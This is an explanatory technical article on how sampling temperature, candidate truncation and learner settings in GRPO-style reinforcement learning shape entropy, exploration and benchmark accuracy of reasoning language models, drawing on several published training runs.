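# How sampling settings during reinforcement learning change what a language model learns

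## How sampled responses become changes in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and an optimizer adjusts the weights so that outputs with high scores become more probable. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such use at scale to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, where the grades came from a second model trained on human preferences. Since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, much of the work has relied on automatic checks of whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

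The attempts differ because a language model generates text by random sampling. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *policy* is the model viewed as this distribution over next tokens. A program draws one token at random from the distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model emits an end marker or the response reaches a maximum length. A *rollout* is a complete response generated this way during training, or a whole episode if the model works as an agent that calls tools and reads their results.

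Settings such as temperature can reshape the policy's probabilities before sampling, so rollouts may not follow the policy exactly. The distribution they are drawn from is called the *sampler*.

### One training step

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to *GRPO++*, Wolfe's overview of the algorithm and its fixes, most open-source reasoning models are trained with GRPO.

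A step begins with a batch of prompts, and the sampler produces a group of G rollouts for each one. Olmo 3, an open model that Wolfe suggests as a sensible starting point, uses 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, or 512 responses per step. A checker then grades each response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical study of DeepSeek's recipe, used a simple rule that gives a response 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A response that reaches the correct answer by chance therefore gets the same score as one that derives it cleanly.

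Rewards become *advantages* by comparison within the group. With $r_i$ the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, there are two versions in use:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

The original GRPO divides by $\sigma$. A variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, omits this division. In both versions, every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a second network of comparable size to estimate the baseline. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network.

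For a group of eight with 0/1 rewards, the two formulas give:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of a correct / wrong rollout, no division | The same, divided by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

(In the last row there is nothing to compare, so the whole group teaches nothing. Such a group is *uninformative*.)

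The objection to dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further and says these lopsided groups get systematically larger advantages than evenly split ones. The arithmetic supports a milder claim. When eight responses split 7–1 between right and wrong, only the odd one out gets a large advantage. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 44% of the total for a 4–4 group without the division and 66% with it, so the evenly split group still has more weight.

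How much this matters in practice is unclear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps and changed the normalization one piece at a time. Dr. GRPO ended at 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy on two random seeds, against 52.6% for the standard version, a gap about as large as the difference between the seeds. Dr. GRPO also drops a second division, by each response's length. That division makes the push per token stronger for short correct answers and weaker for long wrong ones. The effect on length was easier to see. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removing both divisions stopped response length from growing wildly and made incorrect responses substantially shorter.

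The last part of the step is the update itself. The *learner* is the copy of the model whose token probabilities the optimizer differentiates. For a sampled token $y$ with advantage $A$, the optimizer follows the gradient of $A \log \pi_y$, where $\pi_v$ is the policy's probability for token $v$. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives what this does to the logit $z_v$ of every token in the vocabulary, for a step of size $\eta$:

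$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,(\mathbb{1}[v = y] - \pi_v)$$

The bracketed term is $1-\pi_y$ for the sampled token and $-\pi_v$ for every other token. A positive advantage therefore raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

Suppose a mathematical solution has reached the end of a line, and the policy allows four next tokens: "So" with probability 60%, "Then" with 25%, "But" with 11% and "Wait" with 4%. One rollout draws "Wait", rechecks the previous line, finds an error and ends up with an advantage of +1. Take $\eta = 0.5$, which is large enough to make the effect visible. The logit of "Wait" rises by 0.48, and the other three fall by 0.30, 0.125 and 0.055. The falls always add up to the rise. From this, *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) concludes that an update can only redistribute probability among tokens. The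 probability of "Wait" rises from 4% to 7.8%. If the same rollout had ended with an advantage of −1, "Wait" would have dropped to 2.0%, and only "So", already the most likely token, would have gained, rising to 65.6%.

The formula treats every position as if it had its own logits, but a network shares its weights across all positions, so an update at one position also changes probabilities at others. GRPO also multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the learner's current probability for that token to its probability when the rollout was drawn, and clips that ratio to limit how much repeated updates on the same rollouts can change the model. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. It also penalized drift away from a reference copy of the model, a penalty that recent reasoning runs often drop.

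### What the reward can act on

The update rule applies advantages only to sampled tokens. An unsampled token's logit still changes, but only as a side effect of updates to the sampled tokens, and in proportion to the probability it already had. Training can therefore reinforce only behaviour that the sampler produces. For example, suppose "Wait" would lead to the right answer nine times in ten, but none of the eight rollouts samples it. The checker then has no response containing "Wait" to grade, so the update includes no reward signal in its favour.

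Yang and colleagues note that in ordinary text generation, the next state is the old text with one token appended, so all the randomness comes from the token distribution. The sampler therefore determines which responses the reward can score.

### Temperature and candidate truncation

*Temperature* is a number $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual form, with $\mu$ for the sampler:

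$$\mu_v = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. As $T$ approaches 0, the sampler picks the most likely token every time.

*Candidate truncation* removes unlikely tokens altogether. The program keeps a set $S$ of the most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero, and divides the survivors by their combined probability, so that $\mu_v = \pi_v/\pi(S)$ inside the set. The common rules differ in how they choose $S$:

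- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token with $\pi_v \ge m \cdot \max_u \pi_u$, where $m$ is a fraction such as 0.1.

Top-k keeps the same number of candidates however confident the policy is, while the other two rules keep fewer when the policy is more confident.

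The settings give the four tokens above these probabilities. The last row assumes that all eight rollouts in a group reach this position.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.4 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 60.0% | 76.8% | 50.6% | 62.5% |
| "Then" | 25.0% | 17.8% | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| "But" | 11.0% | 4.5% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| "Wait" | 4.0% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 0.69 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
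| Chance that "Wait" appears in a group of 8 | 28% | 7% | 46% | 0% |

The first two tokens total 85%, below the top-p threshold of 95%, and the third brings the total to 96%. Top-p therefore keeps these three tokens, removes "Wait", and divides each remaining probability by 0.96. Top-k with $k = 3$ would keep the same tokens, as would min-p with $m = 0.1$, whose threshold here is 6%.

The columns for T = 0.6 and top-p look fairly similar for the most likely tokens, and "So" even gains less under top-p. They differ greatly for "Wait", the least likely token. At low temperature it is rare but can still appear in a larger group of rollouts, whereas top-p truncation removes it, however many rollouts are sampled. The settings also interact, since inference software usually applies temperature before top-p. At T = 1.4 the top three tokens total only 92.7%, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps all four.

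### Entropy and pass@k

The table's entropy row puts a number on variety. For one position, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v$$

measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when four tokens are equally likely. The entropy of a policy is the average of this quantity over the tokens of many responses, as in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). Typical averages are well below the 1.02 of the example, because most positions in a text are nearly decided. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, found that in a nine-billion-parameter model's rollouts the top token alone passed the 0.95 threshold at 60% of positions.

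Training can go wrong when a policy's entropy is too low or too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes both problems. In *entropy collapse*, the policy becomes nearly deterministic too early, so training stays stuck in a few ways of reasoning. In *entropy explosion*, the policy becomes so random that noise outweighs the learning signal.

The update rule pulls the policy toward entropy collapse when the tokens it already prefers also tend to appear in the better responses, as one would expect of a model that is already fairly good at the task. Each time "So" appears in a rollout with a positive advantage, its share grows. The sampler draws "So" fifteen times as often as "Wait", but each draw of "Wait" moves the logits much further. If the advantage were unrelated to which token the sampler drew, and the sampler matched the policy, these updates would cancel on average. *Revisiting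 Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main drivers of the collapse.

A model may have to lose some entropy to improve. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues, $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, in which performance $R$ rises as entropy $H$ falls, up to a maximum of $b - a$ at zero entropy. However, Wolfe quotes the team behind DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as reporting that a slow upward trend in entropy helped their model. DAPO loosens GRPO's clipping rule to keep entropy up, so the formula probably describes runs that do nothing to maintain entropy.

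Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on mathematics, starting from an entropy of 0.30 nats and an accuracy of about 45% on held-out problems. In one version, entropy fell to 0.07 nats by step 100, yet accuracy was between 61% and 69%. In another, entropy passed 4 nats by step 50, and accuracy was zero. The two versions differed only in how they treated responses with no gradable answer, most of which were cut off at the length limit.

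An explosion shows up in accuracy soon enough. A collapse may not, because accuracy looks at one response at a time. That is the reason for *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $c$ per independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-c)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Take a benchmark of two problems. One model solves each of them half the time; another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $k = 8$ the first model scores 99.6% and the second still scores 50%. A training run that turned the first model into the second would leave the accuracy curve flat.

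### Learners that divide by the temperature and learners that do not

When the sampling temperature $T$ is not 1, the rollouts come from softmax$(z/T)$, where $z$ is the vector of logits. To compute the probability of each sampled token, some learners divide their own logits by the same $T$ first, while others compute softmax$(z)$, as though the temperature had been 1. For example, if the sampler draws "Wait" with probability 7.3% at $T = 1.4$, a learner that divides by $T$ also uses 7.3% in its update, but one that does not uses 4%.

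The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library, *grpo_trainer.py*, has one line of code that divides the logits by the sampling temperature just before it computes log-probabilities. A comment there cites Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which documents the same step in OpenAI's original code for training on human preferences. The trainer also computes its logged entropy after the division, so two runs with identical weights and different temperatures will log different entropies. Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers in 2026 and found that 13 divide by the temperature and five do not. They could not determine whether the remaining one does.

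Truncation raises the same choice. A learner can score each sampled token against the full vocabulary, or only against the candidates that survived truncation. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents that operate computers, does the latter and applies the temperature as well:

$$p(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in S]\,\exp(z_x/T)}{\sum_{u \in S}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $S$ is the candidate set that the program recorded when it drew the token. The learner reuses this set because its weights may have changed since then, so a new top-p calculation could produce a different one. A difference between the learner's distribution and the sampler's is called *sampler mismatch*, and it can raise or lower entropy on its own.

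Someone setting up a run therefore has the following to fix:

1. The sampling temperature.
2. Whether that temperature stays constant or changes, over the course of the run or within a response.
3. The length limit. *DeepSeekMath* stopped responses at 1,024 tokens; an example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, modelled on DeepSeek-R1's training, allows 32,768.
4. The reward for a response that hits the limit before it finishes.
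5. Any candidate truncation, and whether the learner applies the sampler's temperature and candidate set.
6. The group size, which is 8 for Olmo 3, 16 in Hugging Face's example and 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

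## Choosing the sampling temperature

*POLARIS*, a training recipe by An, Xie and colleagues from the University of Hong Kong, ByteDance and Fudan University, reports that developers usually set the training temperature either to the value a model's makers recommend for ordinary use, often 0.6, or to 1.0. Neither choice has much to do with what training needs. The recommended temperature is meant to produce one good answer, while GRPO needs a group of answers that differ enough in quality to compare. A temperature of 1.0 is convenient mainly because the sampler then matches the policy whether or not the learner divides its logits by the temperature.

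### Effects on a group of rollouts

At a low temperature, the rollouts for a prompt resemble one another. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts at T = 1. A group of eight attempts then contains both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. At T = 0.6, the sampler might follow the model's most likely approach nearly every time. Only 34% of groups are then mixed, whether that approach works and the success rate rises to 95%, or it fails and the rate falls to 5%. The other groups are uninformative because all eight attempts have the same outcome.

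Low temperature may also harm learning from groups that still contain both correct and incorrect solutions. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, suggest that when the solutions in a group are very similar, the update concentrates on a narrow set of tokens and raises the probability of those that appear often. Entropy then falls, which makes the next groups even more similar. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits an update rule that applies advantages only to sampled tokens.

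At a high temperature, a model tries more approaches but also makes more mistakes. One odd token rarely ruins a short answer, but reasoning models write long ones. He and colleagues report an average of over 10,000 tokens for one family of models on a mathematics contest. Suppose one token in 100,000 derails a solution beyond repair. About 90% of 10,000-token responses would then avoid such an error. If a higher temperature makes these errors ten times as common, only about 37% would. Accuracy can therefore stay almost flat over a wide range of temperatures and then drop steeply. Beyond the drop, most groups contain only wrong answers, and the run uses its compute on responses from which the model learns nothing.

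### Three temperatures on one model

The fullest published comparison is in NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team took a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions and trained it with GRPO on mathematics at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. Responses could run to about 16,000 tokens. Each step used 128 prompts, 8 or 16 responses per prompt and a single update, so every response was sampled from the current weights.

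The tests were AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. AIME scores are averaged over 64 responses per problem, and LiveCodeBench scores over 8. All three trained models answered at a temperature of 0.6, so the lower rows differ only in how responses were sampled during training.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
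|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, answering at 0.6 | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| Starting model, answering at 0.85 | 62.0 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 44.1 |
| Starting model, answering at 1.0 | 61.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 43.6 |
| Trained at 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| Trained at 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| Trained at 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

Of the three temperatures, 0.6 gave the best average results when using the starting model but the worst when training it. Training at 0.6, the recommended serving temperature, would have lowered this run's scores by three points on AIME 2024 and more than four on AIME 2025.

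The case for 0.85 over 1.0 is weaker. The gap is 2.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so the larger gap is probably not due to chance variation in the test score. But that figure covers only the randomness from sampling answers. Repeating the training with a different seed might change the scores by more than that, and the comparison gives only one result per temperature.

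Liu and colleagues' entropy curves are more surprising than their scores. The curves show *temperature-adjusted entropy*, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution after dividing the logits by the training temperature.

| Training temperature | Entropy at the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 nats | stayed below 0.2 |
| 0.85 | about 0.26 | rose gradually to about 0.38 |
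| 1.0 | about 0.40 | fell gradually to about 0.22 |

All three runs started from the same model, so the entropies in the first column differ only because they were measured at different temperatures. The last column shows the effect of training. For any given logits, raising the temperature cannot lower the entropy, so the policy trained at 0.85 would have an entropy of at least 0.38 nats if measured at T = 1, compared with 0.22 for the policy trained at 1.0. Training at the highest of the three temperatures therefore produced a more deterministic policy than training at 0.85.

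Liu and colleagues conjecture that low rewards caused this. Early in training, average rewards were roughly 3–4% lower at 1.0 than at 0.85, and they think the weak reward signal pushed the model back toward what it already did well. The update rule suggests a mechanism. If unlikely tokens mostly make answers worse at 1.0, positive advantages go mainly to likely tokens, and entropy falls. The starting model's scores give this only modest support, since raising the temperature from 0.85 to 1.0 lowered them by less than a point on either AIME. However, the standard test settings included a top-p of 0.95, which removes some of the unlikely tokens that a high temperature promotes, so the test may understate the harm from raising the temperature.

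Liu and colleagues conclude from several trials that, as a rule of thumb, the temperature should keep temperature-adjusted entropy around 0.3. The run at 0.85 fits this rule, with an average of about 0.3. But entropy in the run at 1.0 also passed through 0.3 as it fell, so judging a temperature requires more than one day's reading, because the trend in entropy matters as much as its level.

### Skywork's mathematics runs and NVIDIA's code runs

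At the Chinese company Skywork AI, He and colleagues compared training temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 on an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model. They trained on mathematics problems, with 64 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt, and tested both trained models on AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6. The model trained at 1.0 did better, while the one trained at 0.6 learned slowly and then stagnated.

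Both runs used *adaptive entropy control*, which complicates the comparison. This extra term in the training objective pushes entropy up whenever it drops below a target, here 0.2 nats. It kept entropy around 0.2 in the plotted comparison, yet the run at temperature 1.0 still did better. Maintaining entropy evidently did not fully make up for the lower temperature in the other run. He et al. also report that at 0.6, entropy was very low from the start on mathematics and soon became low on code, reaching near zero within about 100 steps. Enlarging the batch or the group had only minor effects on entropy.

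The paper's account of the early steps is not quite consistent. According to its summary of findings, high temperature gives lower test accuracy at first and larger gains later, but in the detailed discussion the model trained at a lower temperature, 0.6, learns more slowly from the beginning. If the summary is right, someone choosing a temperature from a short trial run could easily pick the wrong one.

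NVIDIA trained a later eight-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Cascade, on code at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Higher temperatures gave better accuracy but less steady entropy curves, and could make training unstable and end in an entropy explosion. NVIDIA chose 1.0, with a top-p of 0.95, and described keeping entropy stable at high temperatures as an unsolved design problem.

The two NVIDIA projects used nearly the same algorithm, with one update per batch and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. At a temperature of 1.0, entropy fell by almost half in training on mathematics but could rise uncontrollably in training on code. The developers attribute the instability on code to the high temperature, but the mathematics run used the same temperature. The task, the starting model or the learning rate may account for the difference. An engineer therefore cannot predict from the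 temperature alone whether entropy will rise or fall.

### POLARIS and its three zones

An and colleagues choose the temperature by measuring the starting model. They sample responses to contest problems over a range of temperatures and record the variety of the responses and their accuracy, averaged over 32 attempts. They measure variety with the *distinct 4-gram* score, which is the number of different four-word sequences in the responses divided by the total number of four-word sequences. A score near 1 means the responses share few phrases. Eight identical responses can score at most 0.125, because every sequence appears at least eight times.

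Variety climbs with temperature. Accuracy rises, levels off and then falls, which gives the three zones. For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, the boundaries on AIME 2024 were:

| Zone | Temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Robust generation | 0.6 to 1.4 | accuracy is at its best and hardly changes |
| Controlled exploration | 1.4 to 1.55 | accuracy slips a little, variety grows |
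| Performance collapse | above 1.55 | noise enters the text and accuracy plunges |

An and colleagues start training at the temperature where accuracy first begins to decline, which was 1.4 for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. When they compared starting temperatures, performance declined during training with the customary 0.6 and 1.0, and a temperature from the controlled exploration zone worked best. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 79.4% on AIME 2025, up from 65.6%. The recipe also changed the training problems and the length limits, so temperature accounts for only some unknown part of that gain.

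The zones move during training. After 800 steps, An and colleagues found that both the robust and the exploratory range had shifted toward higher temperatures, while variety at a fixed temperature had dropped. They therefore raise the temperature between training stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-billion-parameter model | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Seven-billion-parameter model | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

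ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* (2025), the company's account of the same work, explains how the team chose these numbers. Before each new stage, they search for the temperature that returns the variety score to its level at the start of stage 1 (for example, 60 out of 100). When entropy has dropped only slightly, An and colleagues suggest a step of 0.05.

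Logits have no fixed scale, which helps explain these shifts. If training doubled every gap between a model's logits, sampling the new model at T = 2 would give exactly the probabilities that the old one gave at T = 1. Real training doesn't change all the gaps by the same factor, but it tends to widen them, so the trained model usually needs a higher temperature to produce equally varied samples.

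The finished model also becomes less sensitive to its temperature. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 times per problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Before GRPO, higher temperatures hurt accuracy on easy problems and helped slightly on hard ones. Temperature made little difference at any difficulty afterwards. Wider logit gaps would explain this too, since the top token keeps most of its lead when the temperature rises. As a result, An and colleagues recommend serving their four-billion-parameter model at 1.4, well above the usual setting.

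### Why the recommended values differ

The published results look contradictory when reduced to a single number each.

| Source | Starting model and task | Temperatures compared | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 0.6, 0.85, 1.0 | 0.85 |
| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics | 0.6, 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NVIDIA's code runs | Nemotron-Cascade 8B, code | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0, with a risk of instability |
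| An and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.4 at the start |

The teams disagree partly because they tried different temperatures. At Skywork, He and colleagues found 1.0 better than 0.6 and tested nothing in between. Liu and colleagues also got better scores at 1.0 than at 0.6, but their scores were better still at a temperature between the two. ByteDance Seed calls 1.0 too high for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the family Skywork's models also came from. These findings are consistent if the best starting temperature for such models is around 0.7 to 0.9.

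A model's entropy at the start of reinforcement learning explains much of the remaining variation. Supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates written examples, can greatly reduce it. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), increasing fine-tuning from 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the examples lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. At T = 1.0, the longer-trained model then wrote nearly identical responses within each group of eight, so advantages shrank toward zero and learning nearly stopped. On one measure of token entropy, the ratio between the two models grew from 4.3 at step 10 of GRPO training to 12.3 by step 400.

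NVIDIA's starting model had an entropy of about 0.40 nats at the same temperature. The two studies measured entropy on different problems, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but 0.120 at T = 1.0 is lower than the 0.15 that Liu and colleagues recorded at T = 0.6. The same temperature was probably too high for one model and too low for the other.

The highest temperature at which training stays stable also depends on the task. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems and found them stable even at 1.8, whereas An and colleagues saw Qwen3-4B collapse on mathematics at 1.55. The models were not identical, but response length may explain some of the gap, because a shorter response has fewer chances to include a token that ruins it. Li and colleagues capped responses at about 4,000 tokens in their temperature experiments,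 while An and colleagues allowed up to 52,000 in training.

Li and colleagues also noticed that variety tended to settle at similar levels whatever the temperature. Runs that started below the usual level kept losing variety and failed, and a temperature of 0.6 could be low enough to cause this. In such cases the temperature matters mainly because it sets the model's initial variety. NVIDIA varied the temperature by task when training Nemotron-Cascade, using 0.6 for human preferences and instruction following and 1.0 for mathematics and code.

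The effect of temperature also depends on whether the learner divides its logits by the sampling temperature. If it does, training improves the policy as it behaves at that temperature. If it does not, a temperature other than 1 pushes the logits in a way unrelated to which answers were right. Suppose every sampled token had the same positive advantage. The earlier update formula would then, on average, move each token's logit in proportion to $\mu_v - \pi_v$, the sampler's probability minus the policy's. In the earlier four-token example, sampling at T = 0.6 raises the probability of "So" from the policy's 60% to 76.8%, so its logit rises only because it is oversampled. At T = 1.4 its sampling probability is 50.6%, so its logit falls.

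Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, with a positive constant advantage, sampling below T = 1 lowers entropy to first order and sampling above it raises entropy. A negative constant reverses both effects. Advantages sum to zero over the rollouts in a group, but not necessarily over its tokens, because rollouts differ in length. Two teams could therefore use the same model, data and temperature and still see entropy move in opposite directions.

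The best temperature can depend on how often the sampler receives new weights. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics while the sampler ran on old weights, as large training systems often do to save time. When the sampler received new weights every 96 updates, runs at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0 finished within about half a point of each other. When it received them every 192 updates, all three runs at 1.0 collapsed and finished between 47% and 61%, while the three at 0.8 finished near 85%. A temperature of 0.6 gave no more protection than 0.8. The lower temperature helped by keeping the outdated sampler close to the learner for longer, which is unnecessary when the sampler's weights are fresh.

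A claim that 0.6, 1.0 or 1.4 is the right training temperature is hard to apply to another setup without knowing the starting model's entropy, the response lengths and how the learner handles temperature. The method of measuring the starting model to choose a temperature transfers better to other setups than the temperature chosen that way.

### Choosing a value for a new run

Suppose a team wants to train a reasoning model on mathematics. They take 200 problems from the training set and sample 16 responses to each at five temperatures, using the same length limit and candidate truncation as the planned run. At each temperature they compute accuracy, entropy after dividing by the temperature, the distinct 4-gram score, and the share of groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers. These invented figures show a typical pattern:

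| Temperature | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | Distinct 4-grams | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 0.13 | 0.38 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 0.21 | 0.44 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 1.2 | 48% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 1.4 | 31% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 55% |

With 3,200 responses per row, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 0.9 points. The drop from 52% to 51% is too small to distinguish from noise, the drop to 48% is probably real, and the drop to 31% certainly is. The variety score is highest at a temperature of 1.4, so choosing by variety alone would select the worst setting in the table. Mixed groups are rarer at that temperature because so many groups contain only wrong answers.

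NVIDIA's entropy rule gives a temperature of 1.0. The POLARIS rule gives one between 1.0 and 1.2, where accuracy starts to fall. Going from 1.0 to 1.2 would add four percentage points of mixed groups but lower accuracy by three points. That gain is too small to justify the loss, so the team starts at 1.0 and keeps 1.2 as a fallback. If the budget allows a second run, it should use 1.2 for comparison. The team should test both trained models at the same temperature, or the scores will mix the effect of training with the effect of the test temperature.

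Several curves then show whether the choice was wrong:

| Curve | Temperature too low | Temperature too high |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward in the first steps | close to that of a cooler sampler | several points below that of a slightly cooler one |
| Entropy | near zero within about 100 steps | falls steadily from a high start, or climbs without levelling off |
| Distinct 4-grams | keeps falling and never settles | swings sharply |
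| Uninformative groups | nearly identical responses | mostly wrong answers, reached in different ways |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | improves slowly, then stalls | improves little, or collapses |

Rising entropy is a warning when reward falls at the same time, but not by itself, since entropy also rose in NVIDIA's best run. The team should also record entropy at one fixed temperature on a fixed set of responses, because the usual logged value jumps whenever the sampling temperature changes. Early accuracy is less reliable than the other curves, because Skywork reported that the better temperature may give lower accuracy at first.

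If the curves show a clear mistake, restarting from an earlier checkpoint is safer than adjusting the temperature every few steps. Li and colleagues found that even brief continuous changes could permanently alter the variety of the model's outputs.

Suppose instead that the first stage goes well. Accuracy at T = 1.0 has risen to 63%, but the distinct 4-gram score has dropped from 0.50 to 0.41. The team repeats the measurements on the trained model and finds that raising the temperature to 1.2 brings the score back to 0.50, with accuracy still at 62%. That temperature reduced accuracy before training, but it is now reasonable for the second stage.

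## Varying the temperature within a run

A simple schedule raises the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 between two training stages. More elaborate ones change it at every training step, between responses to the same prompt, or from token to token.

Varying the temperature might help at each of these levels. POLARIS showed that as training proceeds, a model needs a higher temperature to produce equally varied responses. The best setting may also depend on the prompt. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that keeping entropy high to the end of training helped on the hardest contest problems, while lowering it late helped on easier ones. Within a response, a word such as "Suppose" may open a new approach, but after "17 × 6 =" only one continuation is right, so extra randomness can only do harm.

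### Holding entropy steady

Liao and colleagues adjust the temperature after every step so that entropy stays where it began. With $H_0$ the average entropy of the first batch, $H_t$ that of the current one and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the rule is

$$T_{t+1} = T_t\left(1 + \frac{T_t \ln(H_0/H_t)}{\ln V + \ln\ln V}\right)$$

When entropy falls, the logarithm is positive and the temperature rises.

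The formula comes from a simplified picture of one position, in which one token has nearly all the probability and every other token's logit is lower by the same gap $\Delta$. Entropy is then about $(V-1)(\Delta/T)e^{-\Delta/T}$. The exponential dominates, so multiplying entropy by $\alpha$ means reducing $\Delta/T$ by about $\ln\alpha$, which requires raising the temperature by a fraction of roughly $T\ln\alpha/\Delta$. Measuring $\Delta$ during training would use a lot of memory, so the rule replaces it with $\ln V + \ln\ln V$, which is 14.4 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. If entropy has halved at T = 1, the rule raises the temperature to 1.048.

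This picture fits positions where the next token is nearly certain. At the earlier choice between "So", "Then", "But" and "Wait", going from 1.0 to 1.048 would raise entropy by only about 2.5%, not double it. The error matters less because the rule runs again at the next step and keeps raising the temperature while entropy is below target. But this doesn't correct a bad target. $H_0$ depends on the starting temperature, so a run that starts too cold will stay too cold.

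The more familiar way to maintain entropy is to add a bonus for it to the training objective. Liao and colleagues object that uninformative groups supply no reward gradient, which leaves the bonus as the only thing pushing on the model for those prompts. They compared both approaches on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model trained on mathematics. The figures are averages over four benchmarks and three training runs, with answers sampled at T = 1:

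| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at a fixed T = 1 | 51.2 | 79.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 49.7 | 78.4 |
| Temperature scheduler | 51.4 | 81.8 |
| Scheduler, with a falling target late in training | 51.9 | 80.7 |

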